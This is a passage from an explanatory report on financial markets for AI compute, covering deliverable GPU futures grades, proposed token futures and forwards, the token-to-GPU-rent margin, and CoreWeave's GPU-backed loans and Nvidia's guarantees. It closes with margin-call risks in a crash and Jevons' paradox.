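Architect's market also needs futures to exchange, and Architect's own futures do not appear to be trading yet. Srinivasan reported in November that Compute Desk had raised $45 million, some of it for physical delivery technology.

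### What a deliverable grade would have to fix

A futures contract that lets any holder insist on delivery has to specify which machines qualify. SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements* illustrates the detail required. SF Compute's contracts cite a fixed version of the document, so later revisions cannot change what a supplier owes.

| Feature | SF Compute's minimum for H100 clusters | Why a buyer would care |
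|---|---|---|
| Chip | Eight H100s per server, in the SXM version with 80 gigabytes of memory each | The PCIe version is usually cheaper and has slower links |
| Interconnect | Eight network links of 400 gigabits per second in each server, with each port reaching at least 95% of that speed | One slow link can hold up a whole training run |
| Location | At most 50 milliseconds from a major cloud storage service; orders can also name a region | Some data must stay in one country |
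| Uptime | Backup power and a response to faults within 30 minutes | A broken machine can stop the others |
| Security | No customer can reach another's GPU memory or network traffic | Model files and customer data are valuable |

Testing also takes time. SF Compute requires up to 24 hours of tests on each server and normally another 48 on the whole cluster. If a seller had to repeat them before each monthly delivery, testing would take up about a tenth of the month. An exchange could certify a cluster once and retest it occasionally, but buyers would then bear more of the risk of faults.

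Uptime is hard to define. Nebius' *Service Level for Compute Cloud* sets a target of 99.5%, which allows 3.65 hours of downtime in a 730-hour month. Under separate terms for some of its systems, Nebius does not count a GPU as failed just because it has slowed down. A futures contract with the same definition of failure would let a seller deliver slow machines.

Security may be the hardest feature to standardise. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of GPU clouds (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's warning that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity". A buyer of futures might not know which neocloud would supply its machines until the contract expired. An AI laboratory would hesitate to copy an unreleased model onto an unknown company's servers, whereas a refinery cares little who pumped its oil.

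#### The seller's reliability

Even two identical machines are worth different amounts if one seller is more likely to go bankrupt. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* therefore treats the seller's identity as part of the contract. In a simplified version of its formula, the fair price is

*F* = *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *R* × *V* − *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the seller survives until delivery, *G* the price from a completely safe seller, *V* the price the buyer paid in advance, *R* the share of it that the buyer recovers in a bankruptcy, and *L* the expected loss from outages. The full version also discounts future payments and allows for a link between bankruptcies and rents.

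If a safe seller charges $3.00 and a buyer paid a riskier seller the same price, the riskier contract is worth less than $3.00. With a 5% chance that the seller goes bankrupt, a 40% recovery of the buyer's payment if it does, and 2 cents of expected losses from outages, the contract is worth $2.85 + $0.06 − $0.02, or $2.89. An exchange would have to make such sellers interchangeable, either by admitting only strong ones or by having the clearing house compensate buyers.

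### Does delivery keep futures close to real rents?

Compulsory delivery would tie futures prices to GPU rents, as it ties WTI futures to the price of crude. Near expiry, neoclouds could deliver GPU time when futures were too expensive, and laboratories could take delivery when they were too cheap. Another advantage is that settlement would no longer depend on a published index.

All this depends on having enough suitable machines. Suppose 4,000 GPUs meet the grade and traders have sold contracts for 5,000. Some sellers can't deliver, as happened with Maine potatoes, and have to buy their contracts back at almost any price. A position limit of a quarter of the deliverable supply would reduce this danger but would cap each trader at 1,000 one-GPU contracts, worth about $2.2 million at $3.00 an hour.

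A looser grade would let more machines qualify for delivery, but sellers would deliver the cheapest ones allowed, as with Kansas City wheat. According to the framework, treating different types of chip as substitutes also overstates how easily customers can switch, because they have to rework their computing jobs.

Contract size is another difficulty. A contract for one GPU for a month suits hedgers but is awkward to deliver, because SF Compute's smallest unit is a server of eight. A training customer might need at least 128 linked GPUs, but a contract that size would cost about $280,000 a month, too much for many small companies.

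Single servers for inference (running trained models) seem the most practical grade to start with. Variant notes that inference needs simpler hardware and can be spread over many sites, and expects it to make up at least 65% of AI compute demand by 2029. Even this grade would become outdated, though, and Nexithon Technologies considers an exchange easy to build compared with a deliverable contract that survives the next generation of chips.

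For now, cash settlement with optional exchange-for-physical trades looks like the cheaper way to start, although it leaves the index problem unsolved. Compulsory delivery would not guarantee buyers GPUs in a shortage, because if a seller fails to deliver and no other machines are available, the clearing house can only pay the buyer money.

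## Contracts on AI tokens

Most software firms don't rent GPUs but pay a model developer by the token, so GPU futures protect them only if token prices follow GPU rents. Noble Markets' *AI Inference Hedging Infrastructure* compares GPU time to crude oil and tokens to jet fuel. An airline that hedges with crude futures still loses if jet fuel alone becomes more expensive. Likewise, if OpenAI raised its prices by 30% to reduce its losses while GPU rents stayed the same, its customers' bills would rise but GPU futures would pay them nothing.

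Some authors would therefore make the token itself the commodity. PoweredbyAI's *Just like gold and oil* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Shanghai Futures Exchange is designing a market in token derivatives. Hyperliquid's policy group has asked the CFTC to allow token contracts as well as GPU contracts. *全球算力金融化加速，上海如何下好先手棋* (张 and 夏, 2026) noted in August that neither token nor GPU contracts had officially launched.

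### A token defined by test scores

A token from a strong model is worth more than one from a weak model, so a futures contract has to specify quality, much as oil contracts specify density and sulphur content. Xing proposes a "Standard Inference Token", which is a token from any model that scores at least 86% on MMLU (general knowledge), 67% on HumanEval (programming) and 92% on GSM8K (school mathematics). He based these thresholds on the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024.

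One contract covers a million standard tokens and settles in cash on the third Wednesday of its month. Traders could buy contracts for the next six months and the four quarters after that. The settlement index averages the providers' prices, weighted by the number of tokens each sells, and no provider can make up more than 30% of the index.

At one million tokens, the contract is far too small. Xing's simulation starts from a price of about $2 per million tokens, so one contract would be worth about $2, less than the $3.65 fee that CME plans to charge its members for trading one GPU contract. Xing also wants professional market makers, each with at least $50 million in capital, to quote prices for at least 50 contracts at a time, or about $100 worth. A contract on a billion tokens would be more practical. It would be worth about $2,000, similar to CME's H100 contract.

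The quality adjustment is a more serious problem. The index multiplies each provider's price by the standard's score and divides it by the model's own score. Suppose the standard scores 86, and one model scores 95 and costs $25 per million tokens while another scores 87 and costs $1. After the adjustment they cost $22.63 and $0.99. The better model is still about 23 times as expensive, because test scores can't rise above 100% but customers will pay many times more for the last few points. The index would therefore depend heavily on how many customers choose each model.

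Xing still prefers token futures to futures on the chips themselves. He objects to chip futures because Nvidia dominates the market, each generation of chips has a short life, and GPUs differ in too many ways to fit one standard. His alternative, futures on GPU time, would convert hours on other chips into H100 hours, much like the conversion that CME dropped.

### What the simulation leaves out

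Xing tested his contract on 10,000 simulated price histories for 2026 to 2028. In his model, the logarithm of the token price, *X*, changes according to

d*X* = *κ*(*θ* − *X*) d*t* + *σ* d*W* + *J* d*N*.

The first term pulls the price back towards a trend, *θ*, that falls by about 30% a year. Half of any gap between the price and the trend closes in a little over three months. The second term adds ordinary random movement. The third adds about three sudden jumps a year, more often up than down. The price at least doubled at some point in roughly 15% of the histories.

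In the central scenario, hedging reduced the standard deviation of a company's cost over 12 months from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens. Xing concludes that token futures would cut cost volatility by 62–78%, a range that 张 and 夏 repeat, but his results for the three scenarios work out to cuts of about 53%, 64% and 70%. The $1.80 is also puzzling, because the parameters he lists would give a standard deviation of only about $0.50 for the price a year ahead.

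The model assumes a single token price and derives the futures price from it, so it cannot test what happens when a company's provider changes its prices and the index does not follow. The assumed price trend is also mild compared with Xing's own figures, which show the price of output from a GPT-4-level model falling from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 two years later, or about 84% a year.

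### Why one token is not like another

Sarantinos (2026), in *The Graded Kilobyte*, rejects the token as a unit because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model writes a report in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, and another needs 1,300 tokens for the same text at $8 per million. The second model's tokens are cheaper, but its report costs 1.04 cents instead of 1 cent. Developers also charge for the reasoning a model does before it answers. If the first model uses 2,000 reasoning tokens and the second uses 5,000, the reports cost about 3 and 5 cents in total.

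Sarantinos would charge only for the answer. The seller would compress the text with zstd, a public program that shortens files by removing repetition, and bill by the compressed kilobyte. The customer could run the same program to check the bill. If the price were $0.004 per kilobyte, a 6,000-byte answer that compressed to 2,500 bytes would cost 1 cent. If the model padded the answer to 12,000 bytes by repeating itself, the compressed file might be 2,700 bytes and cost 1.08 cents, while a bill based on tokens would roughly double.

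Under this plan, a customer who submits a 100,000-token document and asks for a one-word answer would pay almost nothing, although the request is expensive to serve. Sarantinos replies that sellers would set a rate that covers the average request, as insurers do, and that storing repeated inputs makes them cheaper to process. He also expects prices to change every few minutes, so no seller would be stuck with a bad rate for long. But every customer would still pay the same rate per kilobyte, so the others would keep subsidizing customers with long documents and short answers.

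Compression measures the quantity of text but not its quality, and customers often cannot recognise a subtly wrong answer even after reading it. Sarantinos would have an independent "expert" grade models by testing them on new tasks they could not have memorised and by hiding test questions in about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The strongest public model would be Grade-100, and weaker ones might be Grade-97 or Grade-85. Forwards and, eventually, exchange-traded futures would then settle against an index of the prices paid for graded kilobytes.

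The expert would make money by buying tokens from developers and selling graded kilobytes at a slightly higher price, so it would be grading the goods it sells. Sarantinos would bar it from taking payment from developers for grades and require it to match every forward it sells with a purchase. Beyond these rules, he relies on competing experts to expose bad grades. He works for Veltisto.ai, which is developing a commercial version of the proposal.

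### A forward on one model's price

Two companies that care about the same model's price can sign a contract on that price without a standard token. *TokenBank*, by Nexilume Research, describes a cash-settled forward on a chosen API price, which is what software developers pay to send requests to a model.

Suppose a software firm expects to use 2 billion tokens next month and agrees to a forward price of $5 per million for them. It still buys the tokens from its usual supplier. As with cash-settled GPU futures, the payment on the contract offsets any change in the price, so the total cost stays at $10,000.

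If the firm uses only 1 billion tokens and the price ends at $4, it spends $4,000 on tokens and $2,000 on the forward, so its tokens cost $6 per million even though the price fell. The firm also depends on the other company to pay, because the platform does not guarantee the contract as a clearing house would. A party that cannot pay in full defaults without making even a partial payment.

Nexilume tested the forwards on 899,441 language model requests, taken from 42 days of a public log. It assumed starting prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, then reshuffled the data in week-long blocks to create 1,000 versions of the 42 days for each of five price paths. Each forward carried a 1.2% fee and covered all of the firm's forecast spending, which Nexilume based on the previous 18 days.

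| Assumed price path | Change in average spending | Standard deviation, without → with forward | Share of runs over budget, without → with forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +$26 | $1,145 → $1,145 | 62.2% → 63.3% |
| Rises steadily by 30% | −$305 | $1,152 → $1,191 | 72.1% → 61.4% |
| Falls steadily by 30% | +$358 | $1,140 → $1,100 | 54.1% → 65.5% |
| Seven-day spike of 80% | −$304 | $1,108 → $1,164 | 72.7% → 60.7% |
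| Rises when usage is high | +$25 | $1,151 → $1,150 | 63.0% → 63.8% |

When prices rose, the forward saved money on average but made spending slightly less predictable, because the firm tended to receive larger payments when its bills were smaller. Even with constant prices, the standard deviation of spending was $1,145, so most of the uncertainty came from the number and size of the requests. A price contract cannot remove that uncertainty.

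The forecast was also poor. A 1.2% fee of $26 implies that the forward covered about $2,200 of spending, but the requests in the log cost about $3,400 at the starting prices. A software firm whose use of AI is growing quickly could easily make the same mistake.

Nexilume chose the price paths itself, so the results show how the contract works in each case, not how often it would save money. Every dollar the buyer gains comes from the seller. The final path is the most worrying for hedgers, because the forward barely changed the outcome for a firm whose provider raises prices at busy times, and such a firm would want protection most.

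### The margin between tokens and GPU rent

In oil trading, the "crack spread" is the difference between the price of crude and the price of the fuel made from it. It is roughly what a refiner earns before its other costs. A company that rents GPUs and sells tokens has a similar margin.

Suppose a GPU produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, or 2,000 a second, and the tokens sell for $0.50 per million. The GPU earns $3.60 an hour. If it rents for $2.50, the company keeps $1.10. In general, with *q* million tokens sold per hour, a token price *p* per million and an hourly rent *r*, the margin is

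*m* = *q* × *p* − *r*.

| Invented case | Million tokens sold per hour | Price per million | GPU rent | Margin per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7.2 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $1.10 |
| GPU rent rises | 7.2 | $0.50 | $3.50 | $0.10 |
| Token price falls | 7.2 | $0.30 | $2.50 | −$0.34 |
| Token price falls, but the GPU's output doubles | 14.4 | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1.82 |
| Customers want only half the tokens | 3.6 | $0.50 | $2.50 | −$0.70 |

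The company could fix its margin in advance by selling token futures at $0.50 and buying GPU futures at $2.50. Suppose the token price then falls to $0.30 and the rent to $2.20. Without the futures, the company would lose 4 cents an hour. The token futures gain $1.44 and the GPU futures lose 30 cents, which brings the total back to $1.10. But if customers want only half the tokens, the total falls to 2 cents.

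The hedge would suit a developer that fears its rivals will become more efficient and cut their prices. If the developer also gets more tokens from each GPU, it keeps the extra revenue.

The number of tokens from a GPU-hour keeps rising, unlike a refinery's output per barrel. Noble Markets cites DeepSeek V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The games company Roblox cut its costs by 90% on the same hardware by storing a model's numbers less precisely and having it draft several tokens at a time. Neither change would show up in GPU rents.

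The margin also changes when a developer moves to another kind of chip or sells tokens at a loss to attract customers. Noble Markets warns that a company hedging its token bill with GPU futures might therefore fail the accounting test for a hedge. The company would then have to report gains and losses on the futures as they occurred, which could make its profits look more volatile than if it had not hedged.

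### Falling prices, short-lived models and list prices

Falling prices kept buyers away from Enron's bandwidth market and could keep them away from token futures too. In Nexilume's test, the forward cost buyers $358 when prices fell. Xing replies that the fall in token prices is temporary. A popular new application can increase demand tenfold within days, while a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build. Even so, he would not launch his contract until 2027 or 2028, when he expects prices to move in both directions.

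Sarantinos accepts that token prices will usually fall and thinks people will trade on how fast. Suppose tokens cost $5 per million today and most people expect $3 in a year. A software firm could buy a forward at $3.20. If progress stalls and the price stays at $5, the firm saves $1.80 per million. This protection is worth having if the firm's business plan depends on cheaper tokens or its token use is growing quickly, but a firm that can comfortably afford today's price doesn't need it.

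By the time Xing wants to launch, the model behind his standard would be three or four years old, and few customers might still want tokens of that quality. Sarantinos avoids this problem by adjusting the grades whenever a stronger model appears, so his Grade-100 forward for next year would follow the price of next year's best model. That suits a company that always upgrades, but not one that wants to keep the model its product is built around.

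An index can also move because customers switch models. In June 2026 Ornn launched daily indices of the prices customers pay for Anthropic's and OpenAI's tokens, according to The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index*, whose author helped found Ornn and has a financial interest in it. Each index divides what customers paid by the number of tokens they bought. Suppose half the tokens a developer sells come from a model that costs $25 per million and half from one that costs $5. The index is then $15. If customers shift to buying 80% of their tokens from the cheaper model, the index falls to $9, although neither price has changed. A firm that used only the $5 model and had bought futures at $15 as a hedge would owe $6 per million tokens on them, more than the tokens cost.

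Sellers' power over prices may be the hardest problem. GPU rents come from many cloud companies, but one developer sets the price of each proprietary model and can change it overnight. Xing's 30% cap limits any one developer's influence on his index. At that weight, a developer that has sold futures would profit from cutting its price only if the futures covered more than 3.3 times the tokens it sells at that price. But The Innermost Loop says no buyer pays the list price. If so, a developer could lower its list price without losing much revenue, which is a good reason to base an index on actual payments, as Ornn does.

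Xing also argues that a public futures price would make it harder for developers to hide how far below cost they are selling. Customers might learn from the futures price, but it would not force developers to charge a particular price.

Models that anyone can download are more promising, because several companies can sell tokens from the same model and compete on price. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that such models account for 75% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, up from 27%. Their tokens are closer to a commodity than those of a proprietary model, although sellers can still run the same model at different speeds and levels of precision. Competition should also push the price of these tokens towards the cost of the GPU time it takes to produce them. GPU futures might then be a good enough hedge for a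 software firm that uses these models, at least until the next improvement in efficiency.

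## Loans backed by GPUs

At the end of 2025, more than four months before CME announced its futures, the neocloud CoreWeave owed $9.7 billion on loans backed by its GPUs. Its lenders had to judge what a GPU-hour would be worth in 2028 or 2030 without a market price. They relied mostly on CoreWeave's contracts with its customers instead.

### How the lender gets its money back

CoreWeave's main tool is the delayed draw term loan (DDTL). Lenders promise a sum, and the company takes it in stages as equipment arrives. A deal usually works like this:

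1. CoreWeave signs a contract in which a customer such as Meta agrees to pay for a block of GPUs for several years.
2. It sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, whose only business is that deal.
3. The new company borrows most of the cost of the GPUs and buys them from CoreWeave.
4. The customer's payments go into the new company's account. The lender collects interest and principal from there before CoreWeave receives anything.
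5. If the deal fails, the lender can take over the new company, including its chips.

Lenders care about the customer at least as much as the chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), lenders on one loan advance 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another, which reports identify as Microsoft's and OpenAI's respectively. Cape Fear also warns that the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. Even with Meta as the customer, the lender relies on CoreWeave to get its data centres running on time.

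Lenders also leave themselves a margin of safety. In *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that they finance 60% to 90% of the equipment. Two of the older agreements require faster repayment if projected contract income falls below 1.40 times the remaining payments.

The two companies are only partly separate. CoreWeave guarantees nearly all the loans other than the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 (DDTL 4.0). If the deal behind that loan fails, its lenders have almost no claim on CoreWeave itself. Under DDTL 2.1, the repayment schedule stays the same even if a customer negotiates a lower price, so CoreWeave would have to make up the difference from other funds unless the lenders agreed to change the schedule.

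### CoreWeave's borrowing in 2026

The table combines CoreWeave's first-quarter accounts (2026) with later loan announcements and Cape Fear Advisors' September figures. SOFR is the overnight interest rate on which American lenders base floating-rate loans.

| Loan | Due | Borrowing cost | Owed at end of September 2026 | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | March 2028 | 15% | $1.1 billion | – |
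| DDTL 2.0 | August 2030 | 11% | $2.8 billion | – |
| DDTL 2.1 | March 2031 | 9% | $2.5 billion | Reportedly Microsoft and OpenAI |
| DDTL 3.0 | August 2030 | 9% | $2.3 billion | OpenAI |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2032 | 7% | $4.6 billion | Reportedly Meta |
| DDTL 5.0 | Late 2031 | SOFR + 4.50% | $2.7 billion | Two with junk credit ratings |
| DDTL 5.5 | Mid-2031 | – | $1.6 billion | Contracts averaging three years |
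| December 2026 loan | Late 2032 | SOFR + 3.00% | Not yet issued | Meta |

The loans became cheaper mainly because the customers whose contracts back them became more creditworthy. CoreWeave still has a junk rating, meaning that rating agencies see a considerable risk of default. Yet Moody's gave DDTL 4.0 a rating of A3, well within investment grade. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, calls it the first GPU-backed financing with such a rating. Meta's contracts are worth at least $19 billion according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), which is more than twice the size of the loan.

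In May, CoreWeave raised $3.1 billion against contracts with two customers that are themselves junk-rated. CoreWeave (2026) announced that strong demand had cut the margin by half a percentage point, but the margin was still 2.25 points above the floating-rate margin on DDTL 4.0.

The $2.6 billion loan in August changed the lenders' position more. In earlier deals, the customer contracts lasted at least as long as the debt, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). The August loan runs for about five years, but its contracts average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). Repayment in roughly the final two years therefore depends on what the GPUs rent for then.

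By autumn, investors had become nervous about CoreWeave's debt. The company owed $46.9 billion at the end of September, including $17.6 billion on the seven loans. Its interest bill for the quarter was $846 million, about four times its operating income (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion that quarter.

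In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called near-term capacity "effectively sold out" (Fortune, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold-out capacity as revenue more than doubles*, 2026). The company's backlog of contracted revenue grew from about $55 billion in September 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025) to $132.5 billion a year later.

In early December, 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026) put the yield on one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds at about 16%, while banks were offering a new loan against a Meta contract at about 7.6%. On the loan's final size of $4.35 billion, that gap comes to about $365 million a year. Investors ordered more than $10 billion of the loan, and CoreWeave got the margin down to 3 points, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The margin was still 0.75 points higher than on DDTL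 4.0 in March, though the same customer was reportedly behind both loans.

### Guarantees from chip makers

SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) argues that financing became one of the main obstacles to building AI data centres in mid-2026, after shortages of buildings and then of chips. Nvidia responded with revenue guarantees for neoclouds. Under an earlier $6.3 billion agreement with CoreWeave, which AllMind dates to 2023, Nvidia pays for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell and can use that capacity itself.

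The totals have grown quickly. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that by that date Nvidia's guarantees could have cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for OpenAI sites, but that it had paid nothing. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* uses a broader measure, which Parekh's *AI* (2026) breaks down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, such as promises to buy capacity, and more than $7 billion invested in the cloud companies.

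Google does something similar to sell its own chips. It has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of data-centre rent if the tenants default, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*.

Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) reports that in Ohio, Nvidia supports some lease and power payments and guarantees the value of parts of the finished site in case OpenAI defaults. When reports in July put the possible guarantee at $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day because investors worried about circular financing, in which a supplier pays for its customers' purchases.

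Nvidia's guarantee is valuable to a lender, but Nvidia would have to pay out in a slump, when it would also be selling fewer chips. It could probably bear the cost, since the $118 billion maximum is about one quarter's revenue and would be reached only gradually, as the sites are built. A similar guarantee from a smaller chip maker would be much less reassuring.

### A fleet of 1,000 GPUs

In this invented example, a neocloud buys 1,000 GPUs and supporting equipment for $50 million. It borrows $35 million of that at 9% for five years, so it owes about $9 million a year. Staff, power and the building cost another $5 million a year. Customers rent the GPUs 80% of the time, or about 7 million GPU-hours a year.

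Lenders compare the income left after running costs with the debt payments. For *N* GPUs, a share *u* of hours rented, an hourly rent *r*, yearly running costs *C* and yearly debt payments *D*,

coverage = (*N* × 8,760 × *u* × *r* − *C*) / *D*.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Hours rented | Revenue | Left after running costs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 80% | $17.5 million | $12.5 million | 1.39 |
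| $2.00 | 80% | $14.0 million | $9.0 million | 1.00 |
| $1.50 | 80% | $10.5 million | $5.5 million | 0.61 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $13.1 million | $8.1 million | 0.90 |
| $1.50 | 60% | $7.9 million | $2.9 million | 0.32 |

Even at a rent of $2.50, this fleet's coverage would be slightly below the 1.40 that some of CoreWeave's lenders look for. A 40% fall in rent cuts coverage by 56% because the running costs stay the same.

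At $1.50 an hour, the neocloud can't pay its lender, but it would still keep the GPUs on, since they bring in twice what they cost to run. Switching them off would make sense only if the price fell below about 71 cents an hour. If the lender repossessed the machines, their next owner would also keep them running, so defaults alone would not end a glut.

During a customer's fixed-price contract, the market rent matters only if the customer stops paying. Suppose this fleet has a three-year contract and a five-year loan, as in CoreWeave's August deal. After three years, the neocloud still owes $15.8 million. If the GPUs then rent for $1.50, they earn $11 million over the final two years, but the loan payments total $18 million.

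### How long a GPU earns its keep

Whether $1.50 is a reasonable fear depends on how quickly GPUs lose their value. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years. On a six-year schedule, the hypothetical fleet would still have a book value of $25 million after three years, well above the remaining debt. If GPUs last only three years, the collateral would be worth nothing by then.

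Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) argues for an economic life of three years. It accepts that old chips keep working, but calculates whether their rent covers running costs, a five-year write-off and an 8% return on the money invested. With GPUs in use 60% of the time, it finds good returns for three years and a shortfall in the fourth. A fourth-year GPU would stay in service because its rent still exceeds its running costs, but it would no longer justify its purchase price.

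The investment firm also argues that a data centre already using all the power it can get can double its output by switching to chips that do twice as much per watt. An old GPU that could still find a customer may therefore lose its place to a new one. If equipment loses its economic value after three years, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were due to invest in 2026 would add to their stock of equipment, and the rest would replace what had lost its value.

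The weak point of this calculation is the rents it uses. They fall from nearly $8 an hour for an H100 in 2024 to less than $1 in early 2026, but the last figure comes from the open market for spare capacity. Index prices a few weeks earlier were $2 to $3, and one-year H100 contracts were getting more expensive at the time. H100s from 2023 are now in their fourth year, and the chip was still renting for almost $3 an hour in late November.

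Lambda's Stephen Balaban calls the three-year estimate "completely false" and says that GPUs remain usable beyond the six years most companies assume. He has an obvious interest in that view, but re-rentals support it so far. SemiAnalysis, for example, found H100 rentals renewed at unchanged rates. MBI Deep Dives notes that when Elon Musk's AI company xAI could not use all its capacity, it sold some to Anthropic and Google.

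All this evidence comes from a shortage, though, and may not apply once supply catches up with demand. Resale prices are harder to judge because companies rarely disclose what they pay for second-hand clusters. Average depreciation rates may not help a lender much either. MBI Deep Dives cites an analysis of a single fleet in which identical GPUs lost value at rates that differed by 30–45% depending on which customer used them.

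### Would futures make loans cheaper?

Brett Harrison of Architect told Transformer that neoclouds have had to become "their own insurance company, their own hedger" as well as builders of data centres. He argues that a tradable forward price would lower neoclouds' financing costs, because lenders could use it to value future revenue.

Suppose, for example, that a cautious lender to the owner of the invented fleet assumes rents will fall to $2.00 an hour and wants coverage of 1.40. It will accept debt payments of at most $6.4 million a year, which supports a loan of about $25 million. If the neocloud can sell futures at $2.30 for the whole five years, the lender can count on that price instead and lend about $31 million. The neocloud gives up 20 cents an hour from the $2.50 it expected, but it needs about $6 million less of its own money or expensive unsecured debt.

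Lenders already impose conditions like this. DDTL 4.0 requires CoreWeave's subsidiary to hedge at least 95% of its floating-rate borrowing against changes in interest rates, and to hedge some of its power costs. Adding GPU rents to these requirements would be a small step once GPU futures are actively traded.

Events in 2026 suggest that the saving from futures would be modest for CoreWeave itself. The effective rate on its loans fell from 15% to 7% without any futures, because it found better customers. Borrowing against Meta's contract became more expensive between March and December while GPU rents were rising, so lenders were probably worried about CoreWeave's total debt or its ability to deliver, and futures don't protect against either.

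The benefit should be greater where loans outlast customer contracts, or where a small neocloud rents by the month and has no customer like Meta to reassure the bank. But CME plans to list contracts only three years ahead, and the part of a loan like DDTL 5.5 not covered by customer contracts begins at about three years. The borrower could therefore hedge that part only gradually, as CME listed later months. It would also need a cash reserve for margin payments. If it had sold futures on a year of the fleet's hours at $2.50 an hour and the price rose to $3.50, it would have to pay $7 million in margin, which is most of a year's debt payments.

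Lenders who relied on the futures price would also be exposed to its faults. If cloud companies kept posted GPU rents high by hiding discounts elsewhere on the bill, banks could lend too much to projects that look more profitable than they are.

### Margin calls in a crash

The Bank for International Settlements, which advises the world's central banks, warned in its 2026 annual report that disappointing returns from AI could cause lenders to pull back suddenly and lead to a "protracted investment bust", according to Transformer. In the economic model in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026), even a modest change in total spending can produce a large swing in investment, because AI hardware becomes obsolete so quickly that companies must keep replacing it.

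If GPU rents collapsed, neoclouds would earn less and some would stop repaying their loans, while the chips that lenders hold as collateral would also lose value. Futures would spread the losses further. Anyone who had bought them would have to post more margin within days, and traders without spare cash would have to sell something, perhaps shares in AI companies. Those sales would push down other prices and lead to further margin calls, a process known as a margin spiral. British pension funds got into one in 2022, when they sold government bonds to meet demands for collateral and drove bond prices down further.

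AI laboratories are natural buyers of futures, so they would be among those paying when the price of GPU time fell. A laboratory that had bought futures on 7 million GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour would owe $7 million if the price fell to $1.50. It would have to pay before cheaper rent made up for the loss, and possibly just as its investors were becoming cautious.

Rama Cont, a professor of mathematical finance at Oxford, thinks the main danger is the debt rather than the futures. The danger "comes from the basic underlying structure of the AI economy", he told Transformer. Companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that current trends will continue. If those trends don't continue, futures would not create the losses, but margin calls could spread them faster.

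Frank Partnoy, a Berkeley law professor who wrote about the collapse of Enron, is concerned about who ends up with the risk. The speculators could be well-capitalised firms or amateur investors who understand the market least. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School argues that AI finance redistributes risk without reducing it. Pension funds and private lenders already hold claims on data centres, including about $27 billion of debt tied to a single Meta project.

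Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, points out that the agency supervises exchanges but has no authority over the technology companies whose prices and products the contracts depend on. She compares the concentration in both industries to the conditions around AIG, the insurer whose $60 billion loss threatened large banks in the financial crisis.

AIG is an imperfect comparison because it had sold protection in private contracts, whereas an exchange's daily margin and clearing house limit how much one trader can owe another. But they don't prevent the selling that margin calls set off. Johnson's point about concentration is harder to answer. Nvidia sells the chips, guarantees some of the borrowers and owns shares in them, so a single shock would hit its sales, guarantees and investments together.

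The critics' scenario also omits the sellers, who receive the margin that buyers have to post in a crash. If the neocloud with 1,000 GPUs had sold futures on a year's hours at $2.50, it would collect $7 million when rents fell to $1.50 and could keep paying its lender. Futures would therefore reduce defaults to the extent that buyers could afford their losses. The effect in either direction would be small at first, since the contracts are not yet trading and CoreWeave alone owes $46.9 billion.

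### DeepSeek and cheaper AI

Cont thinks the trigger could be another shock like the one DeepSeek caused. In January 2025 the Chinese company's efficient R1 model made investors doubt that AI would need so many expensive chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. A new model that needs far less compute could raise similar doubts, as could software that makes use of idle chips. Transformer notes that another Chinese company, Moonshot, unsettled markets more recently with test results that put its Kimi K3 model close to the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

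The usual reply is Jevons' paradox. In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power found more uses. Whether the same holds for GPUs depends on how strongly customers respond to lower token prices. If each GPU produces *g* times as many tokens, developers pass on the whole saving and rents stay the same, the number of GPU-hours that customers need changes by a factor of

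*g*^(*ε* − 1),

where *ε* is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which token use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose efficiency doubles. With an elasticity of 1.5, demand for GPU-hours rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by 29%.

Events since 2023 seem to support the higher figure, because GPUs were still scarce in 2026 even though tokens had become much cheaper. But some of the new demand came from coding agents, which owed as much to better models as to lower prices. Harrison says that demand for computing has risen steadily for 30 years, even as hardware improved.

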